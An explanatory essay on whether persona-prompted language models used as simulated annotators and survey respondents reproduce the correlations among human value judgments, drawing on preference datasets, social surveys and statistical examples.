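# Do simulated annotators preserve the covariance structure of human value judgments?

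## Simulated annotators and how people's values correlate

A simulated annotator is a language model prompted or trained to judge things as a described person, or a member of a described group, would. Survey researchers use simulated annotators in place of human respondents. AI developers use them to pick the better of two chatbot answers, then train other models on the picks. The persona is the description of the person in the model's prompt. It gives a few demographic facts and a party affiliation, and sometimes a life story or the person's earlier answers to other questions.

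Most checks of these models compare answers one question at a time. For example, if 55% of real people support the death penalty, they test whether about 55% of simulated people do too. A question's marginal distribution is the share of people who choose each answer to it, regardless of how they answer other questions. But real people's answers to different questions are also related. Supporters of the death penalty may be more likely than others to want less immigration, though many of them don't. The covariance structure of people's judgments describes how much their answers to each question vary and how their answers to different questions vary together. A model can match every marginal distribution and still get this structure wrong, and several tests have found that simulated opinions are too strongly correlated.

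### What annotators do

Training on large amounts of text teaches a language model to continue a passage but not to do what a user asks, so developers also train it on answers and rankings from human annotators. The usual procedure follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, looking for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. The contractors wrote example answers to prompts, then ranked batches of four to nine machine-written answers to the same prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

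The comparisons trained a reward model, which is a model that learns from preference labels to score AI responses and whose scores then steer the training of another model. Reward models usually rest on an old statistical rule for paired contests, the Bradley–Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give it in essentially this form:

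$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score of a response, and the left side is the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$. This probability is 50% if the two scores are equal and 73% if $y_1$ scores one point higher. Training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

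The same $r$ scores answers for all annotators. If 60% of them prefer the first of two answers, its best-fitting lead is about 0.4 points. That lead depends only on the size of the split, so it is impossible to tell from the scores whether the 60% on this pair are the same people as the 60% on the next.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", and they did not claim that their contractors represented humanity. The annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training set. The small drop suggests that the models generalize to similar annotators,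 but it is weak evidence about people with quite different values.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two public preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. The paper also points out that the major public datasets either give each item to a single annotator or merge several people's labels into one. Merging destroys linked answers, meaning answers to several questions known to come from the same person, and without them nobody can compute how one opinion correlates with another.

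### How models took over from human raters

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead of human raters to judge harmlessness. Their system at Anthropic generated pairs of responses to prompts that invite harmful answers, and the model chose the better response in each pair according to a written principle from a list of roughly ten. The reward model was trained on these choices and on helpfulness labels from people. The team called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Because the model applied a rule and did not represent any particular person or group, it is more a precursor to simulated annotators than an example of one.

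In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted simulated annotators that behaved like people. They were building a cheap sandbox for developing training methods, and a method that works on unnaturally clean labels may fail on human ones. Their simulated pool matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of comparisons, compared with 66% for a held-out crowdworker. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as well but was too consistent, scoring 0.1 on the team's measure of annotator variance, compared with 0.35 for humans. When models were trained harder to maximize a reward based on human labels, they improved up to a point and then got worse, but this decline did not occur with the single prompt's labels. To reproduce it, the team created 13 annotators using different underlying models, prompt formats and worked examples, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

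The variety among AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators comes from prompt wording and randomness. None of them was given a persona or a distinct set of values. AlpacaFarm roughly reproduces how much annotators disagree, which was its purpose. It was not designed to reproduce which annotators disagree with each other, or how their disagreements on one question relate to their disagreements on others.

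Price was another major reason for the adoption of AI labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI preference label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67, excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) now gives less than a cent for the AI label and a dollar or more for the human one. Lambert calls AI feedback a default method in the field, though it has not fully replaced human data. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have the reverse. A wrong covariance structure is a form of bias, so averaging over more synthetic labels will not remove it.

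Personas came from survey research. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University turned the answers of real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a large US survey, into short first-person backstories for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The backstories gave details such as race, gender, age, party, ideology and church attendance, and the model then answered as each respondent. Its answers on presidential votes in 2012, 2016 and 2020 closely matched the respondents' own, though pure independents were the main exception.

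Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* reports that social scientists now use simulated respondents to run pilot studies and estimate sample sizes, and that less varied answers are a known weakness. Nicole Meister, a Stanford graduate student who has compared ways to get a spread of opinions from a model, warned that models can "misportray and flatten a lot of groups" (Stanford, 2025).

### The same percentages, a different population

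Take two yes/no questions and let half the population say yes to each. The figures here are invented.

| | Humans | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 30% | 45% |
| Yes to the first only | 20% | 5% |
| Yes to the second only | 20% | 5% |
| No to both | 30% | 45% |

Both populations come out at 50% on either question, so the simulation passes any test of marginal distributions. A correlation tells the two apart. It measures how far two answers go together across people, from −1 (always opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). For two yes/no questions it is

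$$\varphi = \frac{p_{yy}\,p_{nn} - p_{yn}\,p_{ny}}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

where $p_{yy}$ is the share who say yes to both, $p_{yn}$ the share who say yes then no, and so on, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the overall yes-shares. The human column gives (0.30 × 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.20) / 0.25 = 0.2. The simulated column gives (0.45 × 0.45 − 0.05 × 0.05) / 0.25 = 0.8.

People with mixed views, who answer yes to one question and no to the other, make up 40% of the humans and 10% of the simulated annotators. Predicting that someone's second answer will match their first is therefore right 60% of the time for humans and 90% of the time for simulated annotators. A developer who used the simulated annotators to learn how an assistant serves people with mixed views would find a quarter as many of them as in a human sample of the same size.

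When two questions both split 50/50, as these do, their correlation can be anything from −1 to 1. Lopsided splits narrow the range. If 90% say yes to one question and 50% to the other, the correlation must lie between −0.33 and 0.33. The number of correlations that the yes-shares leave undetermined also grows quickly with the number of questions, since twenty yes/no questions have twenty yes-shares but 190 pairs.

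Randomly flipping a quarter of the simulated answers, AlpacaFarm's rate, turns the 45/5/5/45 population into 30/20/20/30 on average. That exactly matches the human population, so the correlation is now right too. But the mixed views are accidental, and asking the same simulated people again with new random flips would produce a different set of people with mixed views. Some real people's mixed views are presumably accidental too, and finding out how many requires asking them the same questions repeatedly.

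Overall percentages can hide errors about groups in the same way. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A, and a model that swaps the two figures. The model matches the overall support of 50% exactly but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. If we treat group membership as another yes/no question, this example gives another four-cell table, in which the correlation between group and preference is 0.6 among the humans and −0.6 in the model.

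### How human values hang together

A simulated correlation of 0.8 is too high only if the correlation among humans is lower. For political opinion, *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) is the usual starting point. Converse argued that most citizens' opinions show little constraint, meaning that knowing one of a person's opinions does little to help predict the others. The University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research summarizes the thesis as saying that voters tend to lack a clear understanding of ideology and that their opinions are not consistent across issues or over time. Converse contrasted ordinary citizens with elites, whose opinions do line up. Coppock and Green (2022) use "elites" to mean elected officials and party activists. On Converse's account, ordinary citizens' answers to a pair of questions would be distributed more like 30/20/20/30 than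 45/5/5/45.

Political scientists have long disagreed about how best to measure constraint and why measured constraint rose after 1960. Some thought the public had become more ideological, while others attributed the rise to changes in the wording of survey questions. A human correlation matrix (the table of correlations between every pair of questions) therefore reflects how the questions were worded and the year people answered them, so a fair test would give the simulated annotators the same wordings.

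Constraint also has two meanings. Static constraint is the pattern of opinions across people at one moment, as shown in a correlation matrix. Dynamic constraint means that when a person changes their mind on one issue, their related opinions change too. Coppock and Green found no dynamic constraint even in a sample of elites whose opinions were constrained in the static sense. They suggest that elites' opinions may be correlated because other people are more likely to chide elites for inconsistent positions, an explanation with some experimental support. If that is right, a strong correlation between two opinions need not mean that anyone derives one from the other. A simulated annotator that derives each opinion from a general ideology would then be forming its answers in a way that real people often don't.

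There is some reason to expect simulated annotators to overstate how strongly people's values correlate. People who write at length about politics are probably more engaged than people who don't, and Converse found that engaged people's opinions were more constrained, meaning that their views on one issue better predicted their views on others. A model that learned from their writing might well make ordinary citizens' opinions look as consistent as activists'. This explanation is a conjecture, and a test that found over-correlation would not by itself confirm it.

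While Converse asked how strongly opinions go together, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in work published from 1992 on, asked which values go together and which conflict. Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, serve compatible aims, and people who prioritise one tend to prioritise the other. Values on opposite sides conflict, so a person who puts great weight on power (status and control over others) tends to put less on universalism (concern for all people and for nature). The circle has two axes, with openness to change opposite conservation on one and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence on the other.

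Studies in dozens of countries have found roughly this circular arrangement. It is clearer in people's relative priorities than in their raw ratings, because some people rate nearly everything as important, which pushes all the correlations upwards. Researchers therefore usually subtract each person's average rating first. Someone testing a simulator can check whether its correlations follow the circular pattern as well as how strong they are. A model might correctly link conformity with tradition but miss the conflict between power and universalism, or it might get the sign of every correlation right but make the correlations twice as strong as they are in humans.

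### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues included patterns like these in their standard for simulated respondents, which they called algorithmic fidelity. It is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in human groups. The standard has four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell generated responses from human ones (the social science Turing test). They should be able to infer the main facts of the persona from a response (backward continuity). The response should follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content (forward continuity). Finally, the relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour in the generated data should match those in comparable human data (pattern correspondence).

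A tester can apply the Turing test and check both kinds of continuity on one persona at a time. Pattern correspondence exists only across many people, and including it made correlations part of the claim.

Their most demanding test of it used twelve items from the 2016 election survey. For each respondent, the model was given the real answers to eleven items and predicted the twelfth, with each item left out in turn. They then measured the association between each pair of items with Cramér's V, a statistic for categorical answers that runs from 0 to 1. The simulated and human values of V differed by 0.026 on average. Associations in the simulation tended to be strong or weak where they were among people, though some pairs matched much better than others.

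The result is impressive for a 2020 model, but narrower than it looks. Every association calculated for the model paired a generated answer with a real answer from the prompt, never two generated answers, so the real respondents supplied most of the structure. Giving a simulated annotator a few demographic facts and having it answer all the questions would be a harder test. Cramér's V also has no sign. For two yes/no questions it equals the absolute value of the correlation, so the reversed groups in Wu and Bodhwani's example, with correlations of 0.6 and −0.6, would score as a perfect match. The statistic alone could not rule out a wholesale reversal of that kind in Argyle's data, but the close agreement on individual votes makes one implausible.

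Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold for any of the criteria. They asked for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups, one domain at a time. Fidelity may also depend on the model. Members of the same team later compared six open models with and without alignment training to see how that training affects the simulation of human attitudes (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025, *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*).

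### Pluralistic alignment

Much of AI developers' interest in simulated people comes from pluralistic alignment, the project of making AI systems serve people with different values rather than one averaged person. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that standard training on human feedback fits the average preference and treats variation between people as noise. They distinguish three forms of pluralism in models.

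An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive though inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a culture or a school of thought. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a target population does. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The Overton response presents the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions and for leaving the streets as they are. The steered response might focus on the needs of people with limited mobility. The distributional model gives each position as often as residents hold it, say 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

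Persona prompting is a kind of steering, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that if the chosen attribute is too broad, the model may stereotype the people it describes. Statistically, such a stereotype means that the label and the opinion are more strongly correlated in the simulation than among real people.

Distributional pluralism might seem to rule such errors out, since it holds the model to real human frequencies. Wu and Bodhwani write the requirement as

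$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $P_M$ and $P_H$ are the model's and the humans' probabilities of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, within group $g$. Specifying the group catches the reversed subgroups. But the formula has only one question in it, as does the definition that Sorensen and colleagues give. The 45/5/5/45 population meets the requirement perfectly on both of its questions, with three quarters of the people of mixed views missing. A version that protected them would have to cover two answers from the same person:

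$$P_M(y_1, y_2 \mid x_1, x_2, g) \approx P_H(y_1, y_2 \mid x_1, x_2, g)$$

To estimate the human side of that, a researcher needs linked answers, and merged preference labels cannot supply them.

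## Choosing the human judgments to test against

An estimate of the correlation between two questions can use only the people who answered both. When the true correlation is weak, an estimate from $n$ such people is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is roughly 0.3 for ten people, 0.1 for 100 and 0.025 for 1,600. A dataset's total number of answers is a poor guide to $n$, because even a large dataset may have few people who answered both questions.

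### Why most preference datasets fall short

Suppose a developer hires 1,000 raters, and each labels 20 comparisons drawn at random from a pool of 10,000. The expected number of raters who label both of two particular comparisons is

$$1000 \times \frac{20 \times 19}{10000 \times 9999} \approx 0.004$$

The pool contains about 50 million pairs of comparisons. Together, the raters cover at most 190,000 of those pairs, nearly all of them with only one person, which is too few to compute a correlation. The developer would need about 26 million raters to get 100 people per pair. If the 1,000 raters had all labelled the same 20 comparisons, the developer would have paid for the same number of labels, 20,000, and could have computed 190 correlations from 1,000 people each. Researchers can still estimate some structure from sparse labels by assuming that a few traits drive everyone's choices, but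 part of the result then comes from that assumption rather than from the labels.

Many real datasets don't record who gave which label. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that HH, Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless answers, contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters but no way to link the choices made by the same rater. Xu and colleagues urge developers to publish each annotator's labels. They cite HelpSteer2, whose makers first released only averages over five annotators and later added the individual ratings.

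PRISM does record which person gave each rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated answers from 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. The participants wrote their own prompts, so two of them almost never judged the same text. But they all completed the same survey beforehand, rating from 0 to 100 how important it is that a model has various qualities, and these ratings can be correlated across people. Average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were all between 86 and 89, which leaves little room for them to vary together. People disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values (average 54, standard deviation 26). These stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing a response, so a simulator that reproduces the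 survey's correlations might still get the choices wrong.

A follow-up, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has more overlap. After two years, 530 of the participants returned, and each rated four models in four kinds of conversation. But they again wrote their own prompts, and two of the four models were tailored to each participant.

Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset partly to create overlap. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, and at least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts. Ten annotators are enough to show that a prompt divides opinion. But two prompts with ten annotators each can share at most ten, and would share about 0.03 on average if annotators were drawn at random from the whole pool.

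A separate survey by the same team is much better suited to estimating correlations. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the five countries, and each person saw a random 20 of 60 prompts. By the formula above, about 1,600 people saw any given pair of prompts, or 320 per country if the national samples were equal in size. For each prompt, participants chose between a default model response and three hand-picked ones, typically a balanced response and two from opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional versus secular.

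A choice between two answers reveals a value only if the answers differ in that value. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets contained no response that favoured traditional values, or none that favoured survival values (economic and physical security over self-expression). A rater who would have preferred such a response could not show it, and adding more raters would not help. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues therefore asked a model to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values".

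### Surveys that put the same questions to everyone

Large social surveys supply the linked answers that preference datasets lack. The General Social Survey has tracked American opinion since 1972, and its 2024 round has about 3,300 respondents. Barrie and Cerina (2026) used 52 attitude questions from that round in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*. Many of the survey's questions go to only two of three random subsamples, so some pairs of questions share only a third of the respondents. Questions from different years usually have no respondents in common. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026) compares models with 95 General Social Survey items from a range of years. This works for matching marginal distributions, which is the paper's purpose, but it would not work for correlations.

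The World Values Survey covers more countries. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses a version merged with its European counterpart, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and national samples that typically exceed 1,200. The paper classifies 41 of the dataset's 59 groups of questions as concerning what people ought to do or prioritise. The other 18 cover beliefs about the world, such as whether elections are fair, or personal habits, such as attending religious services. Someone testing only value judgments could keep just the first 41, though political scientists who study belief systems often want the other kinds too.

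The European Social Survey includes the Human Values Scale, which measures Schwartz's ten values by asking respondents how much they are like the people in 21 short descriptions. The survey also has many political and social questions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) examines synthetic answers to nine questions of this kind. Among the human respondents, 19% chose the most common answer on whether most people can be trusted, and 44% chose the most common answer on worry about climate change. Questions with widely spread answers are generally better for testing covariance, since lopsided answers limit how strong a correlation can be.

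The PhilPapers Survey covers professional philosophers' moral and philosophical judgments. In 2020, 1,785 philosophers answered questions on topics such as free will, the trolley problem and eating animals. Forty questions went to everyone, and each of another 60 went to a random sixth of the sample, with the option to answer more. A tester who wants to write a persona for each philosopher needs to know who gave which answers, but the answers were anonymous by default. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) therefore used 277 philosophers with public profiles, which list details such as specialism and PhD institution. These philosophers had given only 5,281 of a possible 27,700 answers. If the gaps fell at random, about ten of them would have answered both questions in a typical pair.

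| Human data | People | Answered both of two questions | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, 2024 | about 3,300 | about 1,100 to 3,300, before refusals | US adults |
| World Values Survey, merged version | 156,658 | usually over 1,000 per country | national samples, 92 countries |
| European Social Survey | usually 1,500 or more per country | most of each national sample | national samples, Europe |
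| PhilPapers, 40 main questions | 1,785 | up to 1,785 | professional philosophers |
| PhilPapers, public profiles | 277 | about 10 | 74% North American |
| PRISM, opening survey | 1,500 | nearly all | online workers, 75 countries |
| PRISM, conversations | 1,500 | almost none | the same people |
| Community Alignment, dataset | 3,603 | few or none for most pairs | paid annotators, five countries |
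| Community Alignment, YouGov survey | 15,000 | about 1,600 | national samples, five countries |

### Missing answers and sampling weights

Gaps that researchers create at random, as in the YouGov survey, only reduce the number of people behind each correlation, while gaps that respondents choose can also bias it. Shi and Haupt computed each correlation from the philosophers who had answered both questions, a method called pairwise deletion. They argue that philosophers skip questions they haven't thought much about, whatever their position. But specialists think more about their own subject and often hold unusual views on it. In the full 2020 survey, 78% of specialists in philosophy of religion endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. If non-specialists skip questions about God, theists will be overrepresented in the correlations involving those questions. Pairwise deletion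 also bases each correlation on a different set of people, which can produce a matrix that no single population could have.

The alternative is to fill the gaps. Shi and Haupt rejected filling them with each question's average because this assigns people positions they didn't state and, they say, inflates correlations. With scattered gaps it would usually weaken correlations, since a constant doesn't vary with anything. If only 19% of answers were present and the gaps were independent, a correlation of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.1. Barrie and Cerina used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values predicted from the person's other answers. They also repeatedly resampled the respondents so that their results would reflect the uncertainty. This method is better when most answers are present, but with four fifths missing, the prediction model would largely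 determine the correlations.

Whichever method a tester chooses, they should treat the simulated data the same way. A simple way to do this is to delete each simulated annotator's answer wherever the matching human gave none.

Surveys reach some groups more easily than others, so analysts give more weight to people from under-represented groups. These sampling weights can change correlations as well as percentages, for example if young people are both harder to reach and less consistent in their politics. A tester who weights the human respondents should give each simulated counterpart the same weight.

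### Pooling countries and choosing a population

Combining answers from different countries can create a correlation that exists in none of them. For example, if 80% of people in one country say yes to each of two questions, and 20% do in another country of equal size, the combined answers will be correlated even if the answers to the two questions are unrelated within each country.

| | Country A | Country B | Pooled |
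|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 64% | 4% | 34% |
| Yes to the first only | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Yes to the second only | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| No to both | 4% | 64% | 34% |

The correlation is zero within each country and 0.36 in the pooled data. A simulated annotator given only its country and the national percentages would reproduce that 0.36 without any information about how an individual's opinions are related. If the correlation within each country were 0.3, the pooled human correlation would be 0.55, but the same simulator would still produce 0.36.

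Real countries differ enough for this to matter. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the survey answers of 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. It identified a respondent's country 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. To remove the effect, a tester can compute correlations separately in each country, or subtract the country's average from each answer before pooling. Differences between parties and regions inflate correlations within a country in the same way, but a tester will usually want to keep that effect, because party differences are part of how a nation's opinions are related to each other.

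*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) correlates survey questions using group averages rather than individual answers. It uses weighted averages for 193 World Values Survey questions in ten groups, including men, women, Germans, Latin Americans, liberals and conservatives. This method can show whether a model reproduces which groups differ on which questions, but not whether it reproduces how an individual's answers relate to each other, because averaging removes the link between one person's answers. In the two-country example, the national averages are perfectly correlated although the individual answers within each country are unrelated. Each correlation also rests on just ten points, and the groups overlap.

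The choice of population affects the result even within a single country. If politically engaged people have more constrained opinions, as Converse found and *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes, a simulator that makes everyone sound like an activist could pass a test against activists and fail one against the general public. Professional philosophers are an extreme case because their job is to think through how positions fit together, so a good match with them would be weak evidence that the simulator matches anyone else.

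### Whether people have stable preferences at all

Testing simulated annotators against human answers assumes that those answers express opinions people already held. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many preference labels don't. Some are non-attitudes, Converse's term for answers from people who have no opinion. Others are opinions that people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If most labels are of these two kinds, there may be little structure for a simulator to preserve.

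Their evidence comes from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of them. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges, and judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% to be constructed preferences. These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are overall, because the team selected only inconsistent ratings. In PluriHarms, 17% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points when two prompts had the same meaning but different wording.

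Removing the least consistent PluriHarms annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Some of that gap may be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, dropping inconsistent annotators changes the opinions in the benchmark as well as the noise.

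Repeating the questions deals with the objection better. In the earlier example, the people who answered 30/20/20/30 might firmly hold two weakly related opinions, or they might have the tightly linked opinions of the 45/5/5/45 population and misreport each opinion a quarter of the time. Both cases would give the same results in a single survey. But if researchers asked again, nobody in the first case would change their answer to a given question, while 37.5% would in the second. If everyone answered at random, 50% would change, and the answers to the two questions would be uncorrelated.

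In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) measured how often people change their answers when a question is repeated. In most of their surveys, people chose between two options described by several features, such as two political candidates, and saw the identical choice again a few questions later. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. Better question wording barely reduced this rate, and Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in human decision-making. They also reject the idea that most people have no preferences on major issues. Their result suggests that human answers usually contain real structure along with a good deal of noise, though it doesn't establish this for unfamiliar judgments about AI responses.

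An average of 23% could also come from very different populations. Everyone might depart from a settled view 13% of the time, or 46% of people might pick answers at random while the rest never change theirs. On an evenly split question, asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these cases, because 65.5% of people would give the same answer all three times in both. Asking a fourth time could begin to distinguish them in a large sample, because the figures would become 57% and 60%. Feldman (1989) makes a related complaint in *Measuring Issue Preferences*, arguing that the three-wave surveys used in the long debate over Converse's thesis contain too little information to show how well the competing explanations fit.

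Ghafouri and colleagues point out that few preference datasets contain any repeats, but adding some takes little extra work. A developer could show each rater a handful of comparisons twice, with others in between, and use the results to estimate the test-retest reliability needed to correct correlations for noise. Jenke and King set three conditions for a valid repeat. Nothing relevant may change between the two askings, respondents must not remember the first, and unstable respondents must not be more likely to drop out before the second. Asking twice within one survey mostly satisfies the first and third conditions. On the second, none of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier study with the same design mentioned having seen a repeated question.

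Repeated ratings can't show whether raters understand a question differently. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will look stable, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they read the criteria and testing statistically whether a question works the same way in different groups.

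## How prompting creates or removes correlations between answers

A person carries the same opinions from one question to the next, even when the questions come a month apart, but a simulated annotator may not. If a tester asks each question in a separate call, the model has only the persona to go on each time. If the tester asks everything in one session, the model's earlier answers can also influence the next one. The choice of method can raise or lower the correlations between answers.

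### Where a correlation comes from

Any answer can be split into the average answer for that persona and the person's deviation from it:

$$Y_1 = m_1(P) + e_1, \qquad Y_2 = m_2(P) + e_2$$

Here $P$ is the persona, $m_1(P)$ is the average answer to question 1 among everyone the persona describes, and $e_1$ is how far this person's answer is from that average. For a simulated annotator, $m_1(P)$ is the average answer over many calls with the same prompt.

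Multiplying out the covariance of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ gives four terms. Two of them pair a persona average with a deviation. They are zero, because deviations average to zero within every persona. The other two give the law of total covariance:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2) = \operatorname{Cov}\big(m_1(P),\,m_2(P)\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2 \mid P)\big]$$

The covariance of two answers equals the covariance of their persona averages plus the residual covariance, which is the average covariance among people who share a persona. Suppose the two questions are about trust in parliament and trust in the courts. If well-off graduates trust both more than poor early school-leavers do, that difference adds to the covariance of the persona averages. Some graduates with identical personas will also trust both institutions more than others do, for reasons not included in the persona, and that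 difference adds to the residual covariance.

If every answer is scaled to a variance of 1, covariance and correlation are the same. If the persona explains a share $s$ of the variance in both answers, and the persona averages correlate at 0.9, the averages contribute $0.9s$ to the correlation. The figures below of 19% for humans and 70% for simulated annotators are close to measured values, and the other inputs are invented.

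| | Variance explained by persona | From persona averages | Residual covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 19% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Separate questions, heavy use of the persona | 70% | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Separate questions, slight use of the persona | 5% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Separate questions, human-like use of the persona | 19% | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

The residual covariance is zero for every simulator here because only the persona connects one call to the next. Chance may push an answer above the persona's average, but the next call doesn't include that answer, so its deviation is unrelated (provided the calls don't share a random seed). The same procedure can therefore produce correlations that are far too strong or far too weak, depending on how much the model relies on the persona.

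Even a simulator with perfect persona averages and the right amount of spread would produce a correlation of only 0.17, because asking each question separately removes any correlation that personas don't explain. A simulator whose persona explained 30% of the variance would match the human correlation of 0.27, but it would overstate the part due to personas and miss the rest. A tester can detect this by measuring correlations among people with similar personas, since the human answers would still correlate and the simulated ones would not.

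### A matched test on 14,000 people

Konrad Suchecki and Laurent Florès measured several of these quantities in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They wrote personas for 500 European Social Survey respondents from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts: the person's country, nine details such as age, income and health, and their ratings of 21 values, such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person, on topics such as trust, immigration, climate change and obedience. Every call contained one persona and one question, with no earlier answers, so any correlation between a simulated person's answers had to come through the persona.

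Suchecki and Florès used the same regression to predict human and simulated answers from the 31 facts. On average, the facts explained 19% of the variance in the human answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini's answers also varied less than the humans' did, so they divided the explained variance by the variance of the human answers. This gave 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini, both still far above the human figure of 0.19.

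Gemini ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable output each time, so the prompt should have determined nearly the whole answer. The 30% of Gemini's variance that the regression left unexplained therefore isn't individuality. The regression adds up the separate effects of the facts and can miss the effects of combining them.

The simulated answers were also more strongly correlated with each other than the human answers were. Suchecki and Florès calculated effective dimensions, which count the independent directions of disagreement in the 15 answers. The humans had 9.7, Gemini 5.0 and GPT-5-mini 5.3. Those counts imply a typical (root-mean-square) correlation of about 0.20 for the humans, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. The correlations pool all 28 countries, but country differences contribute similar amounts of variance to the human and simulated answers,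 so pooling probably doesn't explain the gap.

Random error in the human answers might explain some of the difference, since error makes people look less predictable and weakens their correlations. Suchecki and Florès calculated that error alone could explain the gap in predictability only if it made up more than three quarters of the variance in a typical human answer, which is implausible. Error could more easily explain the gap in dimensions. If people's repeated answers correlated at only 0.53, correcting for this would raise the typical human correlation to Gemini's level. Jenke and King found that people changed 23% of their answers when asked again, which corresponds to a repeat correlation of 0.54 on an evenly split question. But opinions on familiar subjects such as religion are probably steadier than the choices in their surveys.

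Suchecki and Florès also tested whether repeating the questions would restore the missing variation. GPT-5-mini answered all 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. Two answers from the same persona to the same question were identical 71% of the time. The variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation that the 31 facts leave unexplained among real people. Repeated calls also can't supply the residual covariance, because the model's chance deviation on one question has no effect on the next, whereas a real person who is more trusting than their persona suggests may also be more positive about immigration than it suggests.

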